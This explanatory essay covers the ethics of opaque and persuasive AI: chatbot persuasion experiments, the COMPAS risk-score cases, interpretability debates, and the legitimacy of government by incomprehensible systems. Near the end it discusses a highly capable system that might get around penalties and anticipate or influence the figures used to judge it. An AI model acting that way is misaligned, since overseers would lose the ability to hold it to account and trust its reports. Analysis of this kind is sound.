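The same 2026 study compared AI with people who persuade for a living or as a sport. It covered 18,978 text conversations. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI systems, funded the research and employed several of the researchers.

The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, among them four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, had three weeks' notice and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Another group had been the top performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm, and half had held about 10,000 or more such conversations in their careers.

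| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters trained with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made more claims, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance.

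The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. This is strong evidence that its advantage came from speed and volume rather than better rhetoric. However, the limit changed reply length, delay and the number of claims together, so the effect of the number of claims alone is unknown.

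The format also favoured the AI, because canvassers normally work face to face and nobody in the experiment could paste in prepared text. An argument from a friend or a trusted doctor might also have been more persuasive than one from a stranger.

Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine, but telling them might not have helped much. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people their partner was an AI did not change how far it shifted their views. Also telling them that it intended to persuade them cut the shift from about 13 points to 6.3. Secrecy about the purpose therefore accounts for roughly half of the effect in that experiment, and the rest remained even when people knew the purpose. A law that only requires chatbots to identify themselves would not address either half.

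### From a changed opinion to changed conduct

People who come to agree a little more with a statement may still not act on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested this in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026). They asked British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, with their names and email addresses. The experiments involved 14,779 people. Talking with an AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

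The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Instructing the model to provide facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign, though it still added 16.2 points. A mixture of all the methods, including emotional appeals and help with planning the next step, added 23.7 points. The researchers compared few methods and models, so they may have missed a weak link between the two effects.

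Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A campaign to get people to protest could therefore succeed without changing many minds. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries little risk, so this result is weak evidence that a chatbot could get someone to march, let alone break the law.

In the comparison with canvassers, the researchers gave people £1 and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence, compared with people who had chatted about something else. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the same people another £1 and found no remaining effect from either.

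Changes of opinion also fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month. Participants in the comparison with debaters were contacted again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The follow-up was not part of the original plan, but any lasting effect is notable after a single conversation of about 14 minutes.

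A campaign would find it hard to reproduce these results, because the researchers paid people to take part and nobody argued the other side. If a campaign got 2 per cent of voters to talk to its chatbot and moved each of them by 13 points, average opinion would shift by about a quarter of a point. If the effect then faded as it did in the follow-up, less than a twentieth of a point would be left after ten months. An opposing campaign with its own chatbot could cancel some of the shift. A feed has a smaller effect on each person, but it reaches people every day, and they don't have to agree to a political discussion first.

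Chatbots that people use daily for work or homework could combine the reach of a feed with the persuasive power of a conversation. Researchers do not yet know whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or wear off. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies behind these chatbots would have influence even if every campaign had equal access to the chatbots, because the companies decide which positions their models will argue for.

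## Which ethical problems are new, and which are old ones made worse?

Persuasion by AI is an old ethical problem on a larger scale, since salespeople and preachers changed people's minds long before chatbots existed. AI lost its persuasive advantage over coached debaters when it had to write about as slowly and briefly as they did, so limiting how much a chatbot writes would make the problem much smaller.

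One way to sort ethical complaints about opaque AI is to ask whether the problem would disappear if the system were open and its output short enough to read. If so, the cause is secrecy or volume. Otherwise, the cause may be reasoning that people cannot follow, or the problem may have little to do with opacity.

### The score Eric Loomis could not contest

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a tool whose formula is a trade secret. The scores put him at high risk of reoffending, and the judge mentioned them when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

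COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and draw on 137 questions, such as how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that nobody could verify a score without knowing how the company behind COMPAS weighted the answers. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal, pointing out that he could check the 21 answers about his criminal record that his report listed, and could argue that the scores were wrong.

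A man who confirms that he has 12 arrests on his record still doesn't know how much they raised his COMPAS score. Loomis and the state could not even agree on how COMPAS used his sex. Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state thought it only compared him with other men.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court set conditions on the use of COMPAS scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must also receive a written warning that the weights are secret, that the scores describe groups, not individuals, and that some studies have asked whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk. The warning gives a judge reason to be careful but no way to tell which scores are wrong. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law-journal article on the case, argues that the court failed to protect the right to due process. The United States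 Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

Loomis's sentence is weak evidence of harm, because the trial judge later said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Glenn Rodriguez's case is a better example. In her 2021 lecture *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, says he did not get parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reported in 2017 that Rodriguez had found the mistake in his answers himself. Because he did not have the weights, he could not show how much the mistake affected his score.

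Such mistakes are probably common. If staff mistype 1 per cent of answers, about three quarters of questionnaires with 137 answers will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁷ ≈ 0.75).

If the company published its formula, Rodriguez could correct the answer and recalculate his score, which would largely solve his problem. But publication would not settle every dispute about COMPAS. *Algorithmic fairness* recounts a 2016 study of defendants in Broward County, Florida, by the news organisation ProPublica. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS was nearly twice as likely to rate Black defendants as higher-risk as it was white defendants. The published formula would show whether COMPAS uses race directly, but the unequal error rates would remain. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2016 that if two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can both mean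 the same thing for each group and have equal error rates, so people would still have to decide which kind of fairness they want.

### Accuracy against explanation

The company's secrecy does not seem to make COMPAS much more accurate. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports that COMPAS was right about 65 per cent of the defendants in one dataset. Study participants who were told after each guess whether they were right reached 64 per cent, and a standard statistical formula reached 68 per cent.

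In the 2018 paper on which her lecture was based, Rudin reports that a model with only three rules, about age and past crimes, is as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant could check such a model in a minute. She concludes that there is often no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, at least for data that come as a table of meaningful facts, such as age, income or number of arrests. According to a 2019 commentary on *Learning certifiably optimal rule lists for categorical data*, Rudin proposed that nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs about as well.

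Rudin also rejects the common compromise of keeping the black box and adding a second model to explain it. If the second model agrees with the first 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and nobody knows which ones. Even when the two models agree, they may use different facts. ProPublica built a formula to imitate COMPAS, found that the formula depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that COMPAS may depend only on age and criminal record, which are correlated with race in these data.

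Her own experience supports her view. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records of cables that went back to the 1890s. The algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. The larger improvements came when the team could see what a model was doing and so found mistakes in the data.

The philosopher Alex John London made the opposing case about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. They have also done great harm with treatments they could explain. Surgeons removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because a plausible theory predicted that this would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. London concludes that careful testing is a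 better guide than a convincing explanation. If an opaque tool finds more tumours than a readable one, a doctor who insists on the readable one will miss tumours that the other would have found, and some patients could die as a result.

He argues that regulators should approve an opaque tool only for specific tasks on which it has passed tests, as they approve a drug for specific diseases. He illustrates this with a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The ratings were accurate because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used them to decide whom to send home would have killed some patients with asthma.

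London uses the example to show that people must be clear about what a model predicts. The example also supports Rudin, because the researchers noticed the danger when a simpler, readable model trained on the same data produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk. Testing against past records would not have revealed the problem, because the prediction was accurate.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Rudin's rule applies where a readable model does about as well as an opaque one, as in criminal justice, and she says she has not yet come across a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. London considers cases where the opaque tool is clearly better, which are more likely with medical images. They disagree most about whether a real gain in accuracy can justify losing an explanation.

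### How many errors can appeals correct?

The answer depends partly on what people do with the explanation. London's critics argue that a doctor may ignore or misuse a tool whose advice she cannot question, so patients could do better with a less accurate tool that she understands. Appeals matter in a similar way. Suppose a benefits office must choose between an opaque tool and an explainable one that makes more mistakes:

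| | Opaque tool | Explainable tool |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 100,000 decisions | 8,000 | 11,000 |
| Share of errors that appeals correct | 10% | 50% |
| Errors that remain | 7,200 | 5,500 |

Applicants who know the reasons for a refusal can point to the mistake, so in this example their appeals succeed more often. The explainable tool starts with 3,000 more errors and ends with 1,700 fewer. To find the point at which the two tools are equal, let s be the share of the explainable tool's errors that appeals correct:

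11,000 × (1 − s) = 7,200

s = 1 − 7,200 / 11,000 ≈ 0.35

The explainable tool is therefore the better choice only if appeals correct more than about 35 per cent of its errors. If few people appeal, or if officials reject most appeals without reading them, the office should choose the opaque tool.

The example also assumes that every error gives somebody a reason to appeal, but an applicant who wrongly receives a benefit won't complain. If half of each tool's errors favour the applicant, appeals can correct only errors in the other half. That leaves 7,600 errors with the opaque tool (4,000 + 3,600) and 8,250 with the explainable one (5,500 + 2,750). The explainable tool would match the opaque one only if appeals corrected about 62 per cent of the errors that people contest.

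Appeals can also overturn correct decisions. If they overturned 2 per cent of the explainable tool's 89,000 correct decisions in the original example, they would add 1,780 errors and eliminate the tool's advantage.

An explanation is therefore most valuable where the injured person knows about the harm and has time to act, as Rodriguez did in prison. Explanations lead to far fewer corrections in cancer screening, because a patient who is wrongly told they don't have cancer has no reason to object until the tumour has grown. People with free time and a lawyer appeal more often, so a tool that leaves fewer errors overall may still leave more of them with the poor.

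### Are people owed reasons?

A count of errors leaves out applicants whom the office correctly refuses. They have no grounds for appeal, but they may still want to know what to change to succeed next time. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, bases a moral right to explanation on this interest. She argues that people need to be able to speak up for themselves in institutions they can't easily avoid, such as courts and the job market. To do that, they need to know the rules in advance so that they can plan, and afterwards how the rules were applied so that they can object.

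On this view, the benefits office would wrong its applicants by keeping them ignorant, even if it made fewer mistakes. The right is not absolute, and it seems weaker where giving an explanation would lead to deaths. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg have since argued that in most cases there is no such right. One reason for doubt is that an explanation often serves some other purpose, such as catching errors or preventing discrimination. An independent auditor may be better at these than thousands of individual applicants, but can't tell a particular applicant how to plan her life.

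John Zerilli and colleagues accused the critics of opaque machines of a double standard, but they still think machines' decisions should be explained, at the same level as human decisions. People justify their actions by citing beliefs and goals, and nobody asks a judge to describe her brain activity. Similarly, a bank could say that its software refused a loan because it treats debts above a third of income as a risk, without mentioning the software's parameters.

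This standard is sensible as long as the account is faithful. Claude's account of adding two numbers by carrying the one was an ordinary explanation, but it was wrong. A judge's stated reasons may also be wrong, but a biased tool may affect every case in the state, not just the cases one judge hears. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied to Zerilli in 2022 that some situations justify a higher standard for machines.

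Machines also have an advantage here, because anyone with access to COMPAS could change a single answer and see how the score changes, whereas nobody can make a judge forget one fact and decide the case again. If the company had allowed this, Loomis and Rodriguez could have learned much of what they wanted to know without seeing the formula. But the company would probably have objected to this too, because an outsider could work out most of the formula after enough attempts.

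### Who is to blame when nobody could have known?

Sometimes people want an explanation to know whom to blame. A responsibility gap occurs when a system causes harm and no person can fairly be blamed. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004 for machines that learn. He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. The maker and the owner of a learning machine may both be unable to predict what it will do, and it makes little sense to blame the machine itself.

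Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald (2026), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values*, give the example of an AI system that studies how much weight a roof can support but fails to account for heavy snow. The roof collapses and kills 50 people. They think people can be held responsible, such as those whose job was to review the study, the developers and the company that sold the system.

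In this example, an open and readable study would close most of the gap. An engineer would know to check that the calculation accounted for snow, and if she approved the study without checking, the fault is hers. If the study were 40,000 pages long and she had a day to read it, the fault would lie more with whoever gave her the task. Employers have always been able to blame a subordinate who could not have done the job properly. An AI system makes this easier because it produces so much for a person to check.

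In a harder case, everybody took reasonable care and the system still failed in a way nobody could have predicted, even with full access. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that there is no responsibility gap here either. Some harms are nobody's fault, as when a well-maintained bridge fails in an earthquake stronger than any on record. If anybody is at fault, it is those who built or approved a system with unacceptable risks. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think the real problem is a lack of control over the machine.

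This reply works well for a single accident, but less well if companies can choose how much they are able to predict. A company that replaces a readable model with an opaque one to save money has made the next failure harder to foresee, and it should not be able to use its ignorance as an excuse. If people judge the decision to use the opaque system as well as the failure, there is usually somebody to blame.

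AI also makes rules that depend on intention harder to apply. Resnik and colleagues point out that science punishes fabricated data far more severely than honest mistakes. An AI system has no intentions that a university could judge, so every result it invents could pass as an honest mistake. Researchers might be tempted to let a system invent data when they would lose their jobs for inventing it themselves. Here too, universities could ask whether the researcher was reckless in relying on the system.

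### Facts that people never disclosed

Some problems would remain even if AI systems were completely transparent. People have traditionally protected their privacy by keeping quiet, but this no longer works well if software can infer a secret from facts that seem harmless. Müller observes that Google may be able to tell things about him that he does not know or would not like to admit, for example about his politics or sexuality. Turning off his phone would not help much, because software can also draw inferences from when he turns it off.

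In 2013, Michal Kosinski and colleagues used the Facebook likes of about 58,000 volunteers to predict traits such as sexual orientation. Given one gay man and one straight man, their model correctly identified which was gay 88 per cent of the time. Few gay users had liked pages explicitly about homosexuality, so the model relied mostly on likes for music, films and other things that seem unrelated to sexual orientation.

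The model was simple and statistical, and experts could read it. Publishing it would have made matters worse, because anybody could then have used it. The remedy is to collect less data or to forbid certain inferences, whether or not people understand how the software makes them. A wrong inference can do as much harm as a correct one. A man whom the software wrongly labels as gay could be in danger in a country that punishes homosexuality, and he may never learn about the label.

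Opacity makes it harder for people to protect themselves. A woman who wants to hide her pregnancy from an advertiser can avoid shopping for baby clothes if she knows the advertiser looks for such purchases. If a model combines a thousand small signals that even its makers cannot interpret, she does not know what to avoid.

The same kind of inference can save lives. Müller describes research on premature babies, whose monitors produce a constant stream of data, most of which hospitals used to throw away. Researchers found patterns in the data that signalled dangerous conditions before the babies had any symptoms. A ban on inferring what nobody has disclosed would have prevented this research too, so a sensible rule has to depend on who makes the inference and what they use it for.

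### Consent to a risk that nobody can explain

A patient gives valid consent only if she knows enough about what she is agreeing to, mainly the likely benefits, the risks and the alternatives. She does not need to understand how the treatment works. Patients can consent to lithium, for example, even though its mechanism is not fully understood. A patient can also consent to the use of an opaque system that has passed good tests, because the doctor can tell her how often it has been wrong.

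Even when the average risk of a treatment is known, patients may not know their own risk. Suppose an opaque system recommends doses of a drug, and 2 per cent of patients suffer serious harm. The risk is 1 per cent for nine patients in ten and 11 per cent for the rest, but nobody knows which patients face the higher risk. The doctor can honestly tell each patient that the risk is 2 per cent. A patient who agrees on that basis has consented to a known average risk, much as earlier patients did when they took drugs that harmed people with a gene nobody had yet discovered.

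If nobody can interpret the system's parameters, publishing them would not tell the doctor which patients are in danger. This problem is old too, but incomprehensible systems will make it more common. Better testing on different kinds of patients may identify the vulnerable group, even if nobody can explain why the system fails them.

Consent breaks down when nobody has a reasonable estimate of the risk. This happens when a hospital uses a system for a task it hasn't been tested on, or when the owner changes the system after the tests. The doctor can then only say that she doesn't know the risk. A dying patient with no other options might reasonably accept that, as volunteers in early drug trials do, but it is a poor basis for treating every patient.

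### Advice that nobody can assess

Bjerring and Busch (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making*, argue that if an AI system gave better diagnoses than doctors, doctors would have a *prima facie* duty to follow it, even when they couldn't see why it was right. A *prima facie* duty holds unless something more important outweighs it. They also think that following such a system would damage the kind of medicine in which doctor and patient decide together. A doctor who doesn't know why the system recommends surgery can't discuss with a violinist whether the reasons for it still apply to someone who would rather lose a year of life than the use of her hand.

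Even if an AI system's diagnosis is correct and the doctor has good reason to accept it, how to treat the disease also depends on what the patient values. The doctor could rely on the diagnosis and still respect those values by letting the patient choose the treatment.

Moral advice is harder to assess than a diagnosis because no later finding, such as a tumour, can show whether it was right. Suppose a hospital asks an AI system whether to end life support for patients who can no longer speak for themselves, and an ethics committee has agreed with its advice in 200 earlier cases. This is some evidence of good judgement. But the advice matters most when the committee would have decided differently, and the earlier agreement is little evidence of who is right in those cases.

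If the system gives reasons that the committee can read, the members can judge them, and the only problem left is the ordinary one of a persuasive adviser. If they cannot follow its reasoning, they can only obey or ignore it. The philosopher Alison Hills argued in 2009 that somebody who does the right thing only because an expert said so lacks moral understanding. Such a person cannot explain the decision to the family or apply the same reasons to the next patient.

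Wood and Rebera argue that a military AI system may correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target and still miss facts that would make a decent person hesitate to shoot. They think no list of such facts could be complete, so people need to keep the judgement that comes with experience. Future systems may recognise these facts better than tired and frightened soldiers do. But a commander would need some way to tell whether they do, and she could lose the ability to judge if she followed a system's advice for years.

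### Who may publish a dangerous discovery?

Openness usually helps people contest decisions and find errors, but it is dangerous when a system discovers how to do something terrible. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small American drug company reported an experiment with a model that normally searched for safe medicines. They set it to search for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it generated 40,000, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted to be more poisonous. The researchers published a warning but withheld the molecules.

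Scientists had to decide whether to publish dangerous findings before today's AI systems existed. In 2011, two teams produced versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked journals to leave out important details, then reversed its recommendation in 2012. People could recognise the danger because they understood the findings.

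With AI, the company that owns the system may be the first to decide whether to release a discovery, before any journal or government has heard of it. The number of discoveries is also a problem. If a system produced 700 results in biology at once, as OpenAI's model did in mathematics, somebody would have to read them all before deciding which were safe to release. A shorter list would solve that problem, but openness and safety would still conflict, because short, clear instructions can do more harm than long, confusing ones.

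Resnik and colleagues want people to make the final decision on whether to publish a study. An AI system might not notice that a study meant to produce a vaccine could also help someone design a virus that vaccines do not stop. But people can miss the same danger if they do not understand the study. Resnik and colleagues call results that nobody can understand or verify "transcendent knowledge." They propose limiting AI research to keep it within human comprehension, and admit this could mean giving up new medicines.

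A narrower rule would hold back results in dangerous fields until independent experts can explain what somebody could do with them. This would stop some harmful publications but also delay some cures, and the experts would often be unable to tell whether a result they were holding back was harmful or a cure.

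## Can a government rely on systems its citizens cannot understand and remain legitimate?

Legitimacy is an authority's right to rule, as distinct from its ability to rule well. A more accurate benefits office is a better one, but accuracy alone doesn't give it the right to decide who gets money. Legitimacy matters more for a state than for a bank, because customers can switch banks, while a state can fine or imprison people who disobey.

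According to *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), critics often call automated decisions illegitimate without drawing on the political philosophy of what legitimacy requires. Some mean that the public will not accept such decisions. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) takes this sociological approach and argues that decisions without comprehensible reasons look arbitrary even when they are correct, which erodes people's belief in the authority behind them. But public acceptance does not establish a right to rule, which even a popular dictator may lack.

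### Danaher's threat of algocracy

The best-known argument about whether government by software is legitimate comes from the philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). Danaher defines algocracy as a system of government in which software collects, sorts and processes the information behind decisions, and so limits what people can contribute to them. This could happen without a machine seizing power, for example if a tax office's software chose whom to audit and its officials only sent the letters.

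Danaher separates hidden systems from opaque ones. A system is hidden if it gathers and uses people's data without their knowledge or consent, which violates their privacy. It is opaque if people can't understand the grounds for its decisions, which threatens the state's right to make those decisions. If a tax office published a full list of the data it held and got everybody's consent, its system would no longer be hidden but could be just as opaque.

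He argues that legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on such software makes both harder. He concludes that this reliance threatens legitimacy.

The premise about understanding is the controversial one, because some philosophers judge a procedure only by its results. Danaher objects that they could end up defending treating witnesses cruelly if it made verdicts more accurate. Philosophers who look only at how a procedure treats people could end up defending a respectful process that reliably leads to disaster. Danaher thinks that results and treatment both matter. Good results therefore count in a system's favour, but they don't remove the objection that citizens cannot understand it.

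He thinks that if the state is to treat taxpayers as moral equals while coercing them, they must be able to examine and challenge the factors its software uses to identify likely tax evaders. Knowing the software's purpose isn't enough, though he does not expect citizens to read the code. He compares this with Amazon's warehouses, where software puts each item wherever there is space, so that very different products share a shelf. The workers know that the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the software's directions. Citizens could end up in the same position with a court system, knowing that its purpose is justice but unable to navigate it on their own.

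Danaher thinks this kind of opacity is hard to remove. He attributes it to secrecy, machine learning, and new programs running on top of older ones, which would take far too long to untangle. Disclosure and more reviewers could therefore reduce the threat a good deal but not end it.

In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. Software does not seem to have such duties, so Volkov thinks the critics need a new argument. His reply is most convincing for a state in which no official is left in charge. But a minister who chooses the software still owes the public reasons, even if the program can't supply them.

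### Why Danaher would not simply ban these systems

Danaher doubts that people could dismantle software that is already everywhere, and thinks that doing so could be wrong. Tax offices are short of staff, and software can find connections between financial records that officials miss. The money it recovers pays for public services. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has argued that automation can also protect minorities from officials' unconscious prejudices, though Danaher points out that programmers can build the same prejudices into the software.

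So he looks for ways to keep the software and still let people take part, and finds problems with all four that he considers:

- Officials could review the decisions. Where nobody can interpret the software, they have nothing to review. Where a few experts can, citizens have to trust those experts instead.
- Drugs or implants could improve people's minds. Even the cleverest human could not follow a calculation involving billions of pieces of data.
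- Citizens could record their dealings with officials. This would give them evidence of what happened but not of why the software decided as it did.
- Everyone could have an AI assistant to interpret the government's systems. Most people would depend on somebody else to build it, and they might simply obey it. In the chess teams of the time that paired a human with a computer, being a top player could be a disadvantage, because top players second-guessed the computer too often.

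He thinks the best hope may be to combine review with improved minds, but nobody has the technology to improve minds that way. AI assistants, however, have become cheap since 2016, and anyone can now ask a chatbot to explain a letter from the tax office. But unless the office gives the chatbot access to its software, the chatbot's explanation of why the software picked that taxpayer will only be a guess, which may be persuasive and wrong.

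### An assumption that had always been true

Danaher was writing mainly about software that governments already used. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a much more capable system. He argues that existing theories of government have trouble with it because they assume "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and ruled think similarly enough to follow each other's reasoning. A judge's 200-page opinion may be hard to read, but a diligent citizen could in principle work through it. Philosophers never had to state this assumption because every ruler had been human.

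John Rawls's account of public reason is one theory of legitimacy that depends on citizens' understanding. Rawls held that a state may use its power only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, and must justify its use of power with reasons they can understand. If an AI system recommends closing a region's only hospital and residents can't follow the justification, they can't tell whether a reasonable person could accept it or whether it depends on valuing their lives less than other people's.

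Accountability depends on the assumption too. An authority is accountable if it has to be open about what it does, justify its decisions to a body such as a parliament, and face consequences if it does badly. A parliament that can't follow the justification has no good basis for deciding the consequences.

In Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, a person is unfree if somebody else has the uncontrolled power to interfere in their life, even if that power is never used, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Citizens escape domination by the state only if they can effectively contest what it does, and they cannot contest an order as arbitrary unless they can tell whether it is arbitrary. A system that nobody could challenge would therefore dominate citizens even if it were benevolent.

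### Why a central bank's checks could fail together

Central banks show that democracies can give a great deal of power to unelected experts. Politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy for short-term gain, so many countries leave interest rates to an independent bank. Rost compares how its overseers hold it to account with how they would fare against a system that far exceeded them:

| Check | Central bank | Far more capable AI system |
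|---|---|---|
| Openness | Publishes minutes and holds press conferences | Could publish its reasoning, but nobody could follow it |
| Justification | Testifies to legislators, whose economists can assess the answers | Legislators could not tell a good answer from a bad one |
| Consequences | Politicians can replace its leaders | There is no person to replace, and the system might get around a penalty |

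If one check on a central bank is weak, the others can still work. When its minutes are vague, for example, legislators can still question its governor or appoint a new one. All three checks on the AI system depend on the overseers being able to judge its work independently, so they are likely to fail together.

Whether the checks fail independently could make a large difference. Suppose each of three checks misses a serious mistake one time in five. If they fail independently, the probability that all three miss the same mistake is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent. If they always fail together, the probability is 20 per cent, so three checks catch no more mistakes than one.

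In a preprint, Rost imagines an AI system that outperforms every human institution across many areas of government but has a limited mandate, which people can suspend and must regularly renew. He assumes that the system at least tries to do its job. Even so, he finds that it fails four of his six tests for reasons that go beyond today's technical limits. Better institutions might solve two of these problems, the tendency of its mandate to grow and the danger of relying on a single system. He thinks the other two, which concern public reason and domination, would require new political theory.

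The system's mandate could grow without anyone breaking the law. A parliament pleased with the system's work on one problem might give it another, and each vote would be democratic. In an emergency, people might welcome a decision that went beyond the mandate and approve it afterwards.

One objection to Rost's conclusion is that it follows from his choice of tests, which he took from theories that require citizens to understand their rulers. He replies that existing institutions get varied results on the same tests, and that central banks largely pass the one on accountability. This shows that institutions can pass the tests, but not that citizens of a well-run state need to understand it. Rost also admits that much depends on whether the system's reasoning is permanently beyond human understanding or only hard to interpret with present tools. If interpretability research could explain it,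 the problem with public reason would become an engineering problem. Chess grandmasters' success in learning from AlphaZero gives some hope of this, although they learned only a few of its ideas.

### Courts and central banks that people already obey

Most citizens could not explain their central bank's last interest rate decision or follow a court's judgment on company law, but few think this makes either institution illegitimate. Danaher calls this dependence on experts a compromise that people should overcome if they can, and he worries that AI will widen the gap in understanding. His view of the compromise seems too harsh, because depending on experts lets people benefit from knowledge they have no time to acquire.

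Central banks and courts are poor precedents for an incomprehensible system, however, because some outsiders understand their decisions. Economists at universities and private banks criticise interest-rate decisions, and lawyers for the losing side look for mistakes in a judgment. A citizen who can't follow the argument can still see whether informed people with different interests agree. She would lose this check if nobody could understand the system's reasoning. The comparison therefore supports a government's use of software that independent experts can examine, even if voters cannot.

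Joseph Raz's theory of authority offers a way to defend a government's use of some systems its citizens cannot understand. Raz argues that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. A father who wants to avoid poisoning his children has good reason to follow official limits on pesticides in food, even if he knows no chemistry. He needs evidence that the limits protect people, but he doesn't need to know how scientists calculated them. Similarly, an opaque tax system could help people pay their fair share, which they already have reason to do.

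Those who judge governments by results alone go further. They argue that if an AI system reduced poverty and prevented deaths, its right to govern should not depend on whether people could follow its reasoning. Rost considers this the best case for government by AI. Rejecting the system would also harm people, since those who would die under a worse policy have at least as serious a complaint as those who don't understand the system's policy.

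David Estlund argues that knowing better does not give anyone the right to rule. Even if political questions have better and worse answers, and some people are more likely to find the better ones, it does not follow that those people should be in charge. He calls the mistake of inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know what a patient ought to eat, but that doesn't entitle her to force him to eat it. People who are to obey an authority need a justification they could accept, and superior knowledge is not enough.

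An elected parliament could provide some of the missing legitimacy by granting powers to an AI system with an excellent record, as it does to central banks. Parliament's authority over the system would then depend on whether it could notice the record getting worse and take the powers back.

### Who supplies the figures?

Both Raz's theory and the argument from results require citizens, or people acting for them, to judge how well the system has done. They can't do this properly if the system also produces the figures they use to judge it.

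Suppose people evade 10 billion euros in tax a year. A government's software detects 4 billion of this and recovers 3.8 billion. The government reports that it has recovered 95 per cent of the evasion it found, but this is only 38 per cent of all evasion. The next year, the software detects 2 billion and recovers 1.96 billion. The reported figure rises to 98 per cent, while the share of all evasion recovered falls to just under 20 per cent. This can happen without anyone lying or the software trying to deceive anyone, because the software can't count the evasion it misses.

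Inspectors could discover the decline without understanding the software. They would check a few thousand randomly chosen tax returns by hand and use the results to estimate total evasion. Human governments need this kind of check too. After 2007, Argentina's official statistics understated inflation for years, and private economists showed this by collecting prices themselves.

An independent count still doesn't show what would have happened without the system. Evasion might have fallen anyway because the economy improved. A government could check by keeping the old procedure in some randomly chosen districts and comparing the results. It could not do the same with a system meant to prevent wars, because there is no second world to compare with. If ten years pass without a war, citizens can't tell whether the system prevented one or there was never going to be one.

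Rost adds that a highly capable system could anticipate how people would measure it and influence the measures. It might also become the only one able to judge whether the figures reflect what people care about. The worry about influence is reasonable, and choosing which decisions to check only after the system has made them would help. But people do not need superhuman intelligence to notice that a figure leaves out something important to them. A patient who waits 14 hours in a corridor knows that a good average waiting time leaves out waits like hers. She is less likely to notice a harm spread thinly over millions of people or one that takes decades to appear.

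Rost suggests that a workable version would have to keep to areas where people can assess the outcomes. On that basis, a government could legitimately use an incomprehensible system to predict demand for ambulances, since anyone can record how long they take to arrive. Its claim to legitimacy would be much weaker if it used such a system to decide which foreign threats justify a war.

### AI that writes and enforces the law

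Legal scholars have begun to ask what happens when AI systems make rules as well as apply them. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) lists early cases. In 2023 a Brazilian city passed a water-meter law that ChatGPT had written. The United Arab Emirates plans to use AI to draft national laws, the US Department of Transportation is reportedly planning to use it for regulations, and some American judges have used it to research and draft opinions.

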